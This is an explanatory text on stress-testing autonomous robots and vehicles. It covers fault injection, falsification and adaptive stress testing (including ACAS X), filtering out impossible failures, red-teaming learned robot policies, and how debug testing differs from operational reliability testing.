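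A single invalid call to a robot's software seldom reveals much, because its programs may not respond until they have finished starting up and its control loops need a continuous supply of sensor readings. ASTAA, developed by the robotics centre NREC, therefore intercepts messages while the robot is working and changes only selected fields. One test might set the speed to infinity in every wheel-speed message between the tenth and twelfth seconds. According to NREC's *Stress Testing for Autonomous Systems*, testers do not need the robot's source code, so a buyer could in principle use the same method.

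The abnormal values come from a dictionary organised by data type. One example is NaN, "not a number", which computers produce for calculations such as zero divided by zero. In most programming languages, testing whether NaN is less than another number returns "false". A planner with the rule "brake if the distance is less than one metre" would therefore not brake if the distance were NaN. Koopman (2018), a member of the team, lists mishandled NaN and infinite values among the bugs it found.

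ASTAA's oracle checks for crashes and freezes, and also for violations of safety rules, such as the rule that a robot must never move while its emergency stop is on. Hutchison and colleagues point out that a vehicle that breaks its speed limit near people can do far more harm than one that stops because its software crashed. They found a ground vehicle that could exceed its safety-critical speed limit and a mobile robot whose arm could hit its base.

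A few unusual inputs were enough to trigger many of the bugs, which makes this kind of testing practical. If a robot's messages have 100 fields and the dictionary has ten abnormal values for each, there are 1,000 ways to change one field and 495,000 ways to change two. A computer can try all the single changes and many of the pairs.

A program can produce an infinite speed even if no real sensor will ever report one. It may calculate speed by dividing the distance between two positions by the time between them, and the result is infinite if two different positions carry the same time stamp. Hutchison and colleagues cite the ExoMars lander, which probably crashed because its software did not allow for timing inconsistencies between sensors. The software treated the craft as already on the ground when it was still several kilometres above Mars. An engineer reviewing a test plan might well have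 dismissed such readings as impossible. Still, if no sensor will report an infinite speed, a team with little time should start with likelier faults.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, say that the method commonly finds defects that extensive field testing has missed. The developers are assessing their own tool, but their reasoning is sound, since ordinary driving rarely produces a NaN at the wrong moment.

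### Choosing faults by predicting their effects

Most faults do no harm, so injecting them at random can waste weeks. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Jha, Banerjee and colleagues injected 5,000 random faults into self-driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu, and none created a safety hazard. About 7% froze or crashed the computer, which the team expects a backup system to handle. About 2% changed a command to the vehicle's controls, and the software recovered every time.

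The software recovers partly because it recalculates its commands 60 to 100 times a second, so a wrong value seldom lasts long. It also filters sensor readings and smooths its commands. The car usually has enough room around it to avoid a crash after a brief mistake.

To find the moments when it does not, the team calculated a safety margin,

$$\delta=d_{\text{safe}}-d_{\text{stop}},$$

where $d_{\text{safe}}$ is how far the car can travel without hitting anything and $d_{\text{stop}}$ is how far it needs to stop. The car is safe while $\delta$ is positive. In one example, it was travelling at 33.5 metres a second when another driver began moving into its lane, which cut the margin from 20 metres to 2. The team then injected a fault that tripled the throttle command, and the car could no longer brake in time. With a margin of 20 metres, the same brief fault might have done no harm.

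The team had a list of 98,400 candidate faults, each of which set one of the software's outputs to its minimum or maximum value. Simulating them all would have taken 615 days, so the researchers instead built a Bayesian network, a probability model of how the car's surroundings, commands and motion affect one another over time. For each candidate, they set one variable to its faulty value and calculated the resulting margin. They kept the faults that reduced a positive margin to zero or less.

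This took less than four hours and left 561 faults. In simulation, 460 of them (82%) produced hazards, all in 68 of the 7,200 scenes.

Comparing 460 hazards with none overstates the benefit of selecting faults. A random draw of 5,000 faults from the same list should have included about 23 of those 460. The team's random injections caused no hazards, probably because many of them flipped bits inside the processor, which seldom affects the car's driving.

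The paper's claimed 3,690-fold speed-up also seems to exclude the time to simulate the selected faults. The 615 days work out at nine minutes per fault, so simulating the 561 selected faults would take another three and a half days. That reduces the speed-up to about 170-fold, which is still a large saving. However, the network may have missed hazards among the 97,839 faults it ruled out.

### Failing a drone's sensors at the worst moment

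In *Avis*, Taylor, Chen and colleagues (2021) first read 394 bug reports from 2016 to 2019 for ArduPilot and PX4, another open-source drone autopilot. They discarded reports that were duplicates, too vague, or unrelated to the flight software. Of the remaining 215 bugs, 44 (20%) were "sensor bugs", meaning the software mishandled a sensor failure.

Of 215 bugs in drone software, 68% were ordinary mistakes in the program's logic, and most of those had no noticeable effect on the flight. Sensor bugs, by contrast, accounted for 40% of the bugs that made a drone crash. Of the sensor bugs, 34% had serious consequences, and 47% could be reproduced with default settings.

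One bug the team later found shows why the moment of failure matters. The drone's acceleration and rotation sensors failed in the last two metres of a landing. The software detected the failure and began its standard response, flying home by satellite positioning. That response is safe at normal flying height, but near the ground satellite positioning is too imprecise to control a change of altitude, and the drone crashed. It could have avoided the crash by finishing the landing.

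Testers cannot inject every combination of faults at every possible moment. A drone with seven sensors has $2^7-1=127$ combinations of failed sensors. If it reads them 1,000 times a second, there are 127,000 possible injections in each second of flight.

Avis reduces this number by concentrating on changes of operating mode, such as from take-off to level flight or from flight to landing. Autopilots often handle failures with different code in each mode, so a failure just after a change may have a different effect from the same failure just before it. Within one mode, failing a sensor a moment later usually makes little difference. Avis also skips tests that are nearly identical. If a drone has a main compass and two spares, for example, failing the second spare should have the same effect as failing the first.

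Taylor and colleagues gave Avis and three other methods two hours on each of two simulated flight plans. They also put five known bugs back into the software to see which methods would find them.

| Method | Unsafe conditions found | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Avis | 165 | 5 of 5 |
| Bayesian selection with Avis's search order | 70 | 2 of 5 |
| Bayesian selection without it | 2 | 0 of 5 |
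| Random injection | 5 | 0 of 5 |

The third row is a weak test of Jha and colleagues' approach. Taylor and colleagues wrote that version, and its model took about ten seconds to assess each possible injection, so in two hours it covered less than one second of flight. The second row is a fairer comparison, and it shows that Bayesian selection is limited by its training data. The model had learned from runs in which nothing went wrong during landing, and it found only one unsafe condition in that phase, while Avis found 24. It also missed a known bug that required satellite positioning to fail and then the battery sensor, because its training data contained no joint failures.

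A single bug can produce many unsafe conditions. Taylor and colleagues traced the conditions that Avis found to ten previously unknown bugs, two of which the autopilots' developers had confirmed. The Bayesian method with Avis's search order found four of the ten.

Avis models only failures in which a sensor stops working, reports that it has failed and never recovers. Its tests therefore don't cover an altitude sensor that keeps sending believable but wrong readings. A test of the delivery robot on the same principle might make its sensors fail as it leaves its charger or enters a lift, but it would miss the late message unless someone had added delays to the list of faults.

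### Learned policies that finish the task unsafely

Tian and colleagues tested two learned policies, RDT and ACT, in simulation by applying eight types of fault, which they call operators. The policies controlled a two-armed robot in six tasks: handing over a block, hammering a block, putting a container on a plate, arranging a burger and fries, opening a microwave and adjusting a bottle. RDT receives written instructions as well as camera images, but ACT receives no instructions, so some faults do not apply to it.

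| Operator | Where it applies | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the target object in the camera images | Both policies, six tasks | 12 |
| Move or turn an object | Both policies, six tasks | 12 |
| Change an object's friction | Both policies, six tasks | 12 |
| Override a gripper command | Both policies, six tasks | 12 |
| Delay an arm's commands | Both policies, six tasks | 12 |
| Remove the target from the instruction | RDT, six tasks | 6 |
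| Swap roles in the instruction | RDT, six tasks | 6 |
| Change when one arm releases the block | Both policies, handover only | 2 |
| Total | | 74 |

The main experiment had five rounds of 120 tests. Each round included all 74 combinations, but only 63 produced valid evidence. The other 11 were almost certainly gripper overrides, the only operator whose injections the team could not always confirm. Of the 600 tests, 515 were valid, and the robot violated a safety rule in 182 of these (35%). Counting the 85 invalid tests as passes would have lowered the violation rate to 30%.

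The robot still completed its task in 82 of the 182 unsafe runs. An oracle that checked only task completion would therefore have passed nearly half of the unsafe runs.

In one such run, the team changed "place the container on the plate" to "place the plate on the container". The robot broke a safety rule by releasing the container too far from its proper position on the plate, but the run later met the condition for success. The same thing happened in an exact replay and in ten more with different random numbers. How unsafe this was is debatable, since a misplaced empty container hurts nobody. The robot also apparently got credit for the original task after receiving the opposite instruction, which is odd. The figure of 82 depends on such scoring rules, and a hospital would need to write its own.

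The injected faults may not have caused all the violations. The team recorded none in 600 runs without faults, but its scoring system counts a safety failure only after the robot has met the situation that the fault was meant to create. If a robot misplaced a container without any injected fault, the system might not have counted the error.

Some faults leave a policy little chance to respond safely. In a separate experiment, all 200 runs of the handover task with altered release timing ended in a safety violation. If the fault makes one arm let go before the other is ready, the block will probably fall whatever the policy does next. The 100% failure rate is therefore a poor measure of the policy's skill, but a developer could respond to it by adding a check that prevents the release until the second arm has a grip.

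Systematic selection found no more failures than random selection. When the team drew valid faults at random, 197 of 546 tests violated a safety rule, and the violations fell into 39 distinct patterns, compared with 27 for EAST's own selection. EAST covered more of the 74 combinations, of which the random method reached only 59 to 63 in each round. Random selection works well when about one fault in three causes a violation, but building a model to find hazards was worthwhile in the driving study, where they made up perhaps one in 200 of the listed faults.

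Testing all 74 combinations can still miss faults outside the list. Tian and colleagues based their operators on 15 earlier papers, which is more systematic than relying on one team's imagination, but those papers could describe only problems that someone had already noticed. None of the eight operators delays a sensor reading, so a delivery robot could pass a test of all eight and still mishandle a delayed reading. Testers can add faults from accident reports and maintenance records, or use guided search to look for unlisted dangerous scenarios. The simulation may also misrepresent contact forces and timing on a real arm.

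### From failures per fault to failures per run

Most working runs contain none of the faults injected in tests, so a robot that fails in 35% of those tests will not fail in 35% of its working runs. In FailBench, Nguyen and colleagues estimate the chance that a failure, if it happened now, would harm a nearby person or object, and multiply it by the severity of the harm. They explicitly leave out the probability of the failure itself. Their measure can help a robot decide to carry a bottle of hot water on the side away from a person, but a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often the robot will drop the bottle.

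To estimate how often late messages will cause collisions, the testers also need to know how often messages are late:

$$P(\text{late and collision})=P(\text{late})\times P(\text{collision}\mid\text{late}).$$

Suppose the team changes the delivery robot's planner to slow the robot when its position data are old, then sees no collisions in 3,000 runs with an injected delay. By the $3/n$ rule, the collision rate in runs with a late message is at most about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If 1 message in 1,000 is late in real use, late messages cause a collision in at most about one run in a million. An ordinary test would need 3 million runs to support that claim, although it would also cover collisions with other causes.

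The shortcut fails if the injected delays occur in different circumstances from the real ones. If crowds make late messages ten times as common when someone steps out, the original robot's real failure rate is one in 100,000. Testers who delay a message in every run, crowded or not, will still see a collision in one run in 1,000. Multiplying that by the overall rate of late messages gives one in a million, which is ten times too low. To avoid this, they would have to record when messages are late in a working hospital and inject delays in the same circumstances.

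## Searching for conditions that make a robot fail

In a fault-injection test, engineers choose the fault and when it occurs, so they can miss combinations they did not think of. With a search program, engineers decide what may vary in a simulator, such as the delay of a message or the moment a person moves. The program then tries combinations, using the result of each run to choose the next.

Falsification means searching for any conditions under which a system breaks a stated requirement. Corso and colleagues define it with a little notation. Let $x$ be the sequence of disturbances in a run, meaning everything outside the system that the program can vary, and let $f(x)$ be what happens as a result. Falsification looks for an

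$$x \quad\text{such that}\quad f(x)\notin\psi,$$

where $\psi$ is the set of outcomes that meet the requirement. One such $x$ is enough, because a single collision disproves "the robot never hits anyone". A requirement such as "the tray eventually arrives" is different. No finite test can disprove it, since a missing tray might still turn up, so engineers have to add a deadline before they can search for failures.

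Some failures are of little use to the engineers. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, point out that an oncoming car can swerve into a self-driving car's lane at the last moment, causing a crash that the self-driving car could not avoid. A falsification program may return that crash and stop. Most-likely-failure search adds a disturbance model, which gives each sequence a probability $p(x)$, and looks for the most probable sequence that ends in failure:

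$$\arg\max_x\; p(x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x)\notin\psi.$$

The search produces one sequence of events that ends in failure. The probability of that sequence is only part of the robot's overall failure rate, which also includes every other way the robot can fail.

### Turning a requirement into a score

To search efficiently, a program needs a score that ranks successful runs by how close they came to failing. If the requirement is that the robot never hits anyone, a natural score is the smallest distance between the robot and any person during the run. The program then searches for disturbances that reduce this distance to zero.

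Requirements with several conditions need more care. Engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or until something else happens. A formula in this language can yield a score called robustness, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not. For example, suppose two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If $h$ and $v$ are their horizontal and vertical distances in feet, the robustness of a run is the lowest value that

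$$\max(h-500,\;v-100)$$

reaches at any moment.

This score can mislead a search. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 150 feet apart vertically, the score is 1,500. Moving them to the same height leaves the score at 1,500, even though a collision is now more likely. Corso and colleagues list this among the known problems with robustness, since the variable with the larger numbers can dominate. Engineers can rescale the variables only if they know the range of each one.

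### A search on the delivery robot

Suppose a simulated version of the delivery robot travels at 1 metre a second and needs half a metre to stop. The search program controls two variables:

- The warning time, $w$, is how many seconds before the robot would reach a spot a person steps onto it. It can be anything from 2 to 10 seconds.
- The message delay, $\ell$, can be anything from 0 to 2 seconds. The robot keeps its speed until the message arrives, then brakes.

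The distance left when the robot stops, in metres, is

$$w-\ell-0.5.$$

A negative value means the robot's stopping point is past the person, so it hits them. If the message arrives on time, the robot always stops at least 1.5 metres away.

The program has no access to this formula. It changes one variable at a time, runs the simulator, and keeps the change if the distance falls.

| Run | Warning time (s) | Message delay (s) | Distance left (m) | Result |
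|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | Starting point |
| 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.0 | Keep the change |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Undo the change |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Keep the change |
| 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Keep the change |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Keep the change |
| 7 | 2 | 2.0 | −0.5 | Collision |

Only 1/128 of the possible combinations cause a collision, so random choices would need 128 runs on average to find one. The search needed seven because it used the distance to determine which changes helped. If the program had recorded only pass or fail, the first six runs would all have had the same result, and it would have had no reason to prefer run 4 to run 3.

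A falsification program could stop at run 7, but a most-likely-failure search would continue. If all warning times are equally common but long delays are rarer than short ones, the most likely collision has a warning time of 2 seconds and a delay just over 1.5 seconds.

The result also depends on the limits the engineers set. If they allowed warning times as short as 0.4 seconds, the robot would hit the person even with no delay. The search for the most likely failure would then return a collision that no braking system could prevent, and the engineers might never learn about the late messages.

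### How search programs choose the next run

Changing one variable at a time is a crude form of optimisation. It works here because the distance falls steadily towards the collision, but in a realistic simulator the search can get stuck at a combination where every small change makes the score worse, although a failure exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing deals with this by sometimes keeping a change that makes the score worse, but less often as the search goes on. Optimisation methods are easy to apply because they need only the inputs and the final score. However, most treat a run as one long list of numbers and ignore that it unfolds step by step.

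The number of possible runs grows very quickly with the number of steps. If a disturbance can take ten values at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ sequences. Tree search saves work by building on the beginnings of earlier runs. If the first 20 seconds of a run brought a person close to the robot, the program can try many continuations from that point. One method, the rapidly exploring random tree, repeatedly picks a random target state and extends the tree towards it from the nearest state already reached. Lee and colleagues note that "nearest" is hard to define when a state mixes different kinds of quantity, such as distances, angles and operating modes.

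Fuzzing began as a way to test ordinary software with large numbers of random inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a pool of inputs and makes small changes to them. If a changed input makes the program do something new, such as run a line of code for the first time, the fuzzer adds it to the pool even if nothing failed. For the delivery robot, the first run in which the planner has to find a detour would become a starting point for further runs. The method can therefore make progress when the distance to a person gives no useful signal.

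Code coverage is less informative for a neural network, which runs much the same code for every image, so researchers have tried to measure how thoroughly tests explore its internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, describes this as a recent addition to falsification. It also notes that falsification needs far fewer assumptions about a network's design than formal proof does and works better on realistic problems.

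Reinforcement learning trains a program to choose each disturbance in response to what has happened so far in the run. The program might learn to make a simulated person step out just after the robot speeds up. Training can take many runs, but the trained program may also cause failures from new starting positions, where a fixed list of disturbances often would not.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing, which Lee and colleagues developed, uses reinforcement learning to find the most likely failure. In reinforcement learning, a program observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and over many attempts it learns to increase its total reward. Normally the robot would be the learner, but here the learner controls the robot's surroundings, and the robot is part of the learner's environment.

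The state $s_t$ describes the robot and its surroundings at step $t$. For the delivery robot, it would include the positions of the robot and the person and the age of the latest message. The action is a disturbance $x_t$, such as a delay to the next message or a step by the person. The disturbance model gives its probability, $p(x_t\mid s_t)$. The aim is to find the disturbances that maximise

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)$$

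among all runs that end in a failure at step $T$.

The reward turns this aim into something a program can learn from:

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\[2pt]-d & \text{if it ends without one}\\[2pt]\log p(x_t\mid s_t) & \text{at each step before the end}\end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure, and $R_E$ is a fixed bonus. The reward uses a logarithm because a learner adds up its rewards, while the probability of a run is the product of its steps' probabilities. The logarithms of those probabilities sum to the logarithm of the product, so the run with the highest sum is also the most probable.

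The bonus must be large enough for an unlikely collision to outscore an ordinary success. A late message and a person stepping out have a joint probability of one in a million, whose natural logarithm is −13.8, so without a bonus the collision scores −13.8. An ordinary run in which the robot stops 1.5 metres from a person who was already in view loses almost nothing for improbability and 1.5 for the miss distance, so it scores about −1.5. The learner would therefore score higher by letting the robot succeed. With a bonus of 100, the collision scores 86.2. A collision that also needed a one-in-a-thousand event would score 79.3, so the learner would score higher by finding the simpler one.

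Lee and colleagues had to apply this to a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. They solved the problem with random seeds. A seed is a number that determines the outcome of every "random" choice at a step of the simulation, so the same list of seeds always produces the same run. Their search builds a tree of seeds in four stages:

1. Start from the beginning of the run and follow branches that have led to high rewards.
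2. At each point, either reuse a seed from an earlier run or try a new one. The rules limit how many new seeds the program may add, so that it revisits old ones often enough to judge them. After 100 visits to a point, the team's settings allow about 25 seeds there.
3. On reaching a point that is not yet in the tree, add it and finish the run with random seeds.
4. Add up the rewards and update the record of every branch along the way.

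When it reuses a seed, the program picks the one with the highest value of

$$Q+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},$$

where $Q$ is the average reward that followed that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to the point, $n$ is how often the program has tried the seed there, and $c$ is a constant. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried, which keeps it from settling too early on one kind of run. At the end, the program returns the seeds of the best run, and engineers can replay the failure exactly.

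### What the search found in ACAS X

Large aircraft carry collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their height when another aircraft comes too close. The established system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of its successor, ACAS X, while the US Federal Aviation Administration was still developing it. They counted a failure whenever there was a "near mid-air collision", meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

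The simulated pilots followed every instruction exactly, five seconds after the first and usually three seconds after any later one. The search controlled how they flew before they responded, and still controlled their turns and speed afterwards. Its disturbance model came from radar records of real air traffic. The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting positions and found near-collisions from 18 of those positions. The team chose starting positions that were likely to lead to trouble, and the search then picked the worst manoeuvres it could find, so 18 in 100 is not the rate at which ACAS X would fail in flight.

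Several failures happened because the two aircraft crossed in height during the five-second delay, and the pilot now underneath then obeyed an instruction to climb. Most failures had more than one cause, such as a crossing combined with a turn that brought the aircraft together sooner.

With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions from 25 of 100 starting positions. In some of them, all three pilots received instructions to fly at the same climb rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The systems coordinate in pairs, and an aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In these runs, all three got conflicting messages. The search found this design weakness independently, but the developers already knew about it and were working on it for both ACAS X and TCAS.

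Other failures were much less realistic. In some, a pilot flew hard against the instruction for five seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated towards another as they were about to pass. Lee and colleagues say that such behaviour is even rarer in reality than in their model, partly because the simulator left out the early warnings that pilots get about nearby traffic. If the disturbance model is unrealistic, the failure rated "most likely" may be unrealistic too.

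The team also compared the search with plain random sampling, giving both the same computing time. Random sampling found no near-collisions, while the search found more as its time increased.

In a further experiment, the researchers ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and changed the search's reward to favor runs in which only one system failed. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions.

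| Which system failed | Near-collisions | Starting positions they came from |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X only | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS only | 39 | 22 |

Developers can use this kind of comparison whenever they replace a system with a new version, because the new version may be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. ACAS X tends to warn pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time to react when aircraft are climbing or descending fast.

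The counts in the table favour ACAS X, but they are weak evidence that it is safer, because several of the near-collisions came from the same starting position and the search did not sample flights as they occur in practice. Lee and colleagues also cite better evidence from large sets of simulated encounters, the biggest with 75 million. In those, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near-collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS.

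### Failures that no robot could avoid

Engineers can waste a lot of time on a failure that no robot could have avoided. They can avoid this by excluding impossible tests from the start. Hildebrandt, Elbaum and colleagues (2020) did this for drones by generating paths that were difficult to follow but physically possible. At each point on a path, their program tried five settings for each of the drone's four motors, 625 combinations in all, to calculate the region the drone could reach next. It then rejected any waypoint outside that region.

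The program favoured the remaining paths that were likely to push the drone off course. The researchers wrote three scoring rules, which all rewarded high speed, and two rewarded it in combination with sharp turns. They also trained a fourth rule on data from earlier flights. They tested the rules on four versions of a simulated drone's control software and measured the drone's largest distance from its intended path.

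The best handwritten rule for each version increased this distance by an average of 55.9% over paths generated without any scoring, and the learned rule increased it by 41.3%. Engineers would not know in advance which handwritten rule works best, so the 41.3% is probably a better guide to what they could expect with an unfamiliar drone. The best handwritten rule added 76% for one version but only 10% for another, which flew at a constant 2 metres a second.

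A follow-up study applied the method to the Parrot Anafi, a commercial four-rotor drone, combining simulation with flights in an outdoor cage 30 metres across. The method produced deviations of up to 6 metres. A deviation that large could be disastrous beside a building but harmless over an empty field, so whether it counts as a failure depends on the requirement.

Another remedy is to check after a failure whether the task was possible. Mehta, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, built AIProbe, a tool that gives each failed task to a separate planner. AIProbe attributes the failure to the robot's software if the planner can solve the task, and to the task itself if the planner can show that no solution exists.

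In one simple simulated world, a software agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. AIProbe, a testing tool, generated 10,000 varied tasks, and the agent failed about 6,815 of them. All of the failed tasks were impossible, usually because lava blocked every route. A tester who looked only at the failure count would have wrongly blamed the agent. The researchers then removed the agent's information about where the lava was. The agent failed about 2,138 of the 3,185 solvable tasks, and AIProbe correctly attributed those failures to it.

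The planner does not always reach an answer. In a version of the game Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on about 7,700 of the 10,000 tasks, leaving their status unknown. It also needs a simulator in which the same actions always have the same effect, so the researchers could not use it on a simulated two-legged walker. Most real robots would present the same problem. For the delivery robot, a simpler calculation would be sufficient to check whether the robot could have stopped in time if all its messages had arrived on schedule.

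*Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) uses a filter that takes less computation and needs no planner. It searches for varied scenes in which a vision-language-action model often fails, but leaves out scenes in which the model always fails, because these may be impossible. This filter could also hide a real defect. If a policy never detects a person under a pale blanket against a white wall, it will fail every time in that scene, and the search will discard the result.

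### The same failure many times over

Once a search has found a failure, small changes to the same conditions will often produce it again, so the total number of failures reported can be much higher than the number of distinct ones. Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe with two fuzzers, CureFuzz and MDPFuzz, on a simulated aircraft collision-avoidance task. On average, CureFuzz reported 268 failures, of which only 17 were distinct, and MDPFuzz reported 183, of which 9 were distinct.

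AIProbe reportedly found about 54 failures on this task, all distinct. It gets this variety from Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each variable into equal intervals and samples every interval. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the paper's tables give failure counts for this task ranging from about 54 to more than 480. In the lava world, CureFuzz found far more distinct failures than AIProbe, although it also ran many more tests.

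The researchers also asked GPT-4o, a language model, to write tasks that the agents would probably fail. On the aircraft task, its suggestions produced about ten times as many failures as AIProbe's but covered about one-eightieth as much of the space of possible situations. Such a concentrated set may help a team fix one known weakness, but a team needs wider coverage to find out how many different weaknesses there are.

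### Searches on robot arms and learned policies

A search can also map the boundary between success and failure. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, did this for simulated robot arms that pick up an object and put it down elsewhere. The first stage split 20,000 runs evenly between two arms, a Franka Panda with a two-fingered gripper and a UR5e with a suction gripper, and varied conditions such as the object's weight and the number of obstacles. The second stage added 10,000 runs on the Franka, in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Runs there are more informative than runs under conditions where the arm almost always succeeds or almost always fails.

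From the Franka's 20,000 runs, Kim derived a formula for the friction $\mu$ at which the arm succeeds half the time with an object of mass $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m)=\frac{1.469+0.419m}{3.691-1.400m}.$$

An engineer could turn this into a rule about which objects the arm may handle. The formula gives a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a 1-kilogram object. However, the paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1-kilogram object, so the engineer should check the rule before using it.

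The second stage improved predictions only slightly. Kim measured how often a statistical model rated a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. That rate rose from 75.4% with the first-stage data to 78.0% with data from both stages. The combined model also had twice as much data from the Franka, which may explain part of the gain.

All 30,000 runs used scripted controllers, not learned policies. Kim tested seven learned entries separately, on a fixed set of 68 scenes. None succeeded in any scene, while a scripted controller succeeded in all 68. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had scored 97.65% on a set of LIBERO tasks in a different simulator.

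The learned policies failed even in the 20 ordinary scenes, with standard lighting and objects, so these zeros suggest a mismatch between the policies and the simulator and are not evidence of rare defects. The scripted controller's perfect score also calls for caution, because scripted control on the same model of arm succeeded in only 33.3% of the 10,000 varied runs of the first stage. The controller's score depends on which objects and conditions the tester includes. Kim had not yet checked any of the results on a physical robot, but planned to do so with 500 runs.

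*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboART, a tool that tries to predict which changes in a scene will harm a learned policy, before anyone sets up the changed scene. It starts with ordinary photographs from the robot's cameras and uses an image-editing model to add a change, such as a person beside the table or a different background. A second model checks that the edit matches the request. The researchers also checked RoboART's predictions on real robots.

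RoboART then measures how much the policy's internal representation of each edited picture differs from its representations of ordinary scenes. It flags a picture as unusual if the difference exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set using the policy's known success rate. If the policy normally succeeds 65% of the time, they choose a threshold that flags 35% of ordinary pictures. If the tool later flags 90% of the pictures with a particular change, it predicts a success rate of 10% under that change.

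The team compared these predictions with more than 500 physical trials of two policies under 12 changed conditions. The average difference between predicted and real success rates was 0.10 for one policy and 0.19 for the other. If the trials were divided evenly, each real success rate came from about 20 runs, so chance could account for a good part of the smaller difference.

Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. This would have been hard to guess, but the tool correctly predicted that the table would matter more. The researchers then collected extra training data in the three conditions where the tool predicted the policy would do worst. After training on this data, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

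An error of 0.10 or 0.19 is acceptable for deciding which conditions to test first or where to collect more data, but far too large for judging whether a robot fails once in a thousand runs. The tool also works only for changes visible to a camera, so it would not detect a late message or a slippery object. People still choose the list of changes, so the tool can miss a dangerous condition that nobody proposed.

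### When a search finds nothing

In the two-aircraft tests of ACAS X, the search found no near-collision from 82 of the 100 starting positions. Unlike a proof, a search covers only the runs it makes, and Lee and colleagues say they cannot tell whether a near-collision was impossible from those positions or the search missed one.

A search is most likely to miss a failure when the score does not change gradually as the tests get closer to it. The Navigation2 path planner, for example, crashed on a line of zero length. Distance to the nearest obstacle would have been no use as a score for finding this crash, because the program worked perfectly as the line got shorter, until the two ends were in exactly the same place.

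A search also cannot find a failure that depends on something it holds constant. The ACAS X simulations gave every aircraft perfect sensors, so the search could not have found a near-collision caused by sensor noise, however long it ran. If engineers tested the delivery robot by varying only the lighting and corridor width, they would never find the late message.

Engineers also cannot apply the $3/n$ rule to a search, because the rule assumes independent runs that represent real use. A search targets unusual runs and uses earlier results to select each one. Of 3,000 runs, 2,900 might be small variations of one harmless situation.

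Engineers can still judge how much an unsuccessful search should reassure them by trying the same search on a known defect. Before testing the repaired delivery robot, they could run it on the old planner, which never checks the age of its messages. If the search misses this known defect, finding nothing in the new planner is little reassurance. If it finds the defect quickly and repeatedly, they have some reason to think it would find a similar one, though not a defect of a different kind.

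## Estimating how often a rare failure will occur

A count of failures from a search, such as the 18-in-100 result for ACAS X, depends on how the search program chose its runs, so it is not a failure rate. If a search makes 1,000 runs of the simulated delivery robot and 400 end in a collision, a better search program would raise that 40% without any change to the robot.

To estimate a failure rate from a list of failures, engineers also need to know how often the conditions that cause each failure occur in real use.

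### Finding bugs and measuring reliability

*On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment* (Bertolino and Strigini) describes finding bugs as the obvious role of software testing and evaluating reliability as a less obvious one. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls these debug testing and operational testing. A debug tester picks inputs that seem likely to cause failures. An operational tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile, so each bug causes failures in testing as often as it would in use.

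Suppose bug $i$ makes a fraction $q_i$ of real runs fail, and a single test has a chance $d_i$ of triggering it. If the team correctly fixes every bug it sees, the expected failure rate after $T$ tests is

$$\sum_i q_i(1-d_i)^T.$$

In operational testing, $d_i$ equals $q_i$. Debug testers hope to make $d_i$ much larger, but this helps little if they succeed only for bugs with a tiny $q_i$.

Suppose a version of the delivery robot has one serious bug, which makes it fail once in 1,000 runs, and 100 minor bugs, each of which makes it fail once in 10 million. A stress test has a 1 in 200 chance of triggering each minor bug, but only a 1 in 20,000 chance of triggering the serious one. After 2,000 stress tests, the team has almost certainly found and fixed all 100 minor bugs, but there is a 90% chance that it has missed the serious one. In that case, the failure rate has fallen by only 1%. If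 the team did 2,000 ordinary runs instead, it would probably find just one bug, but it would have an 86% chance of finding the serious one, and fixing that bug alone would cut the failure rate by 99%.

Frankl and colleagues call this situation the "debugger's nightmare" and show that a tester with good instincts can also face a version of it. In one example, a program has a large bug that causes 1 failure in 100 runs and five small ones that each cause 1 in 1,000. The team wants to reduce the failure rate from 1.5% to 1%, so it has to fix either the large bug or all five small ones. The debug tester runs six tests, one aimed at each bug, with a 50% chance of triggering each small bug and a 1% chance of triggering the large one.

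| Six tests | Chance of finding any bug | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Debug testing | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |

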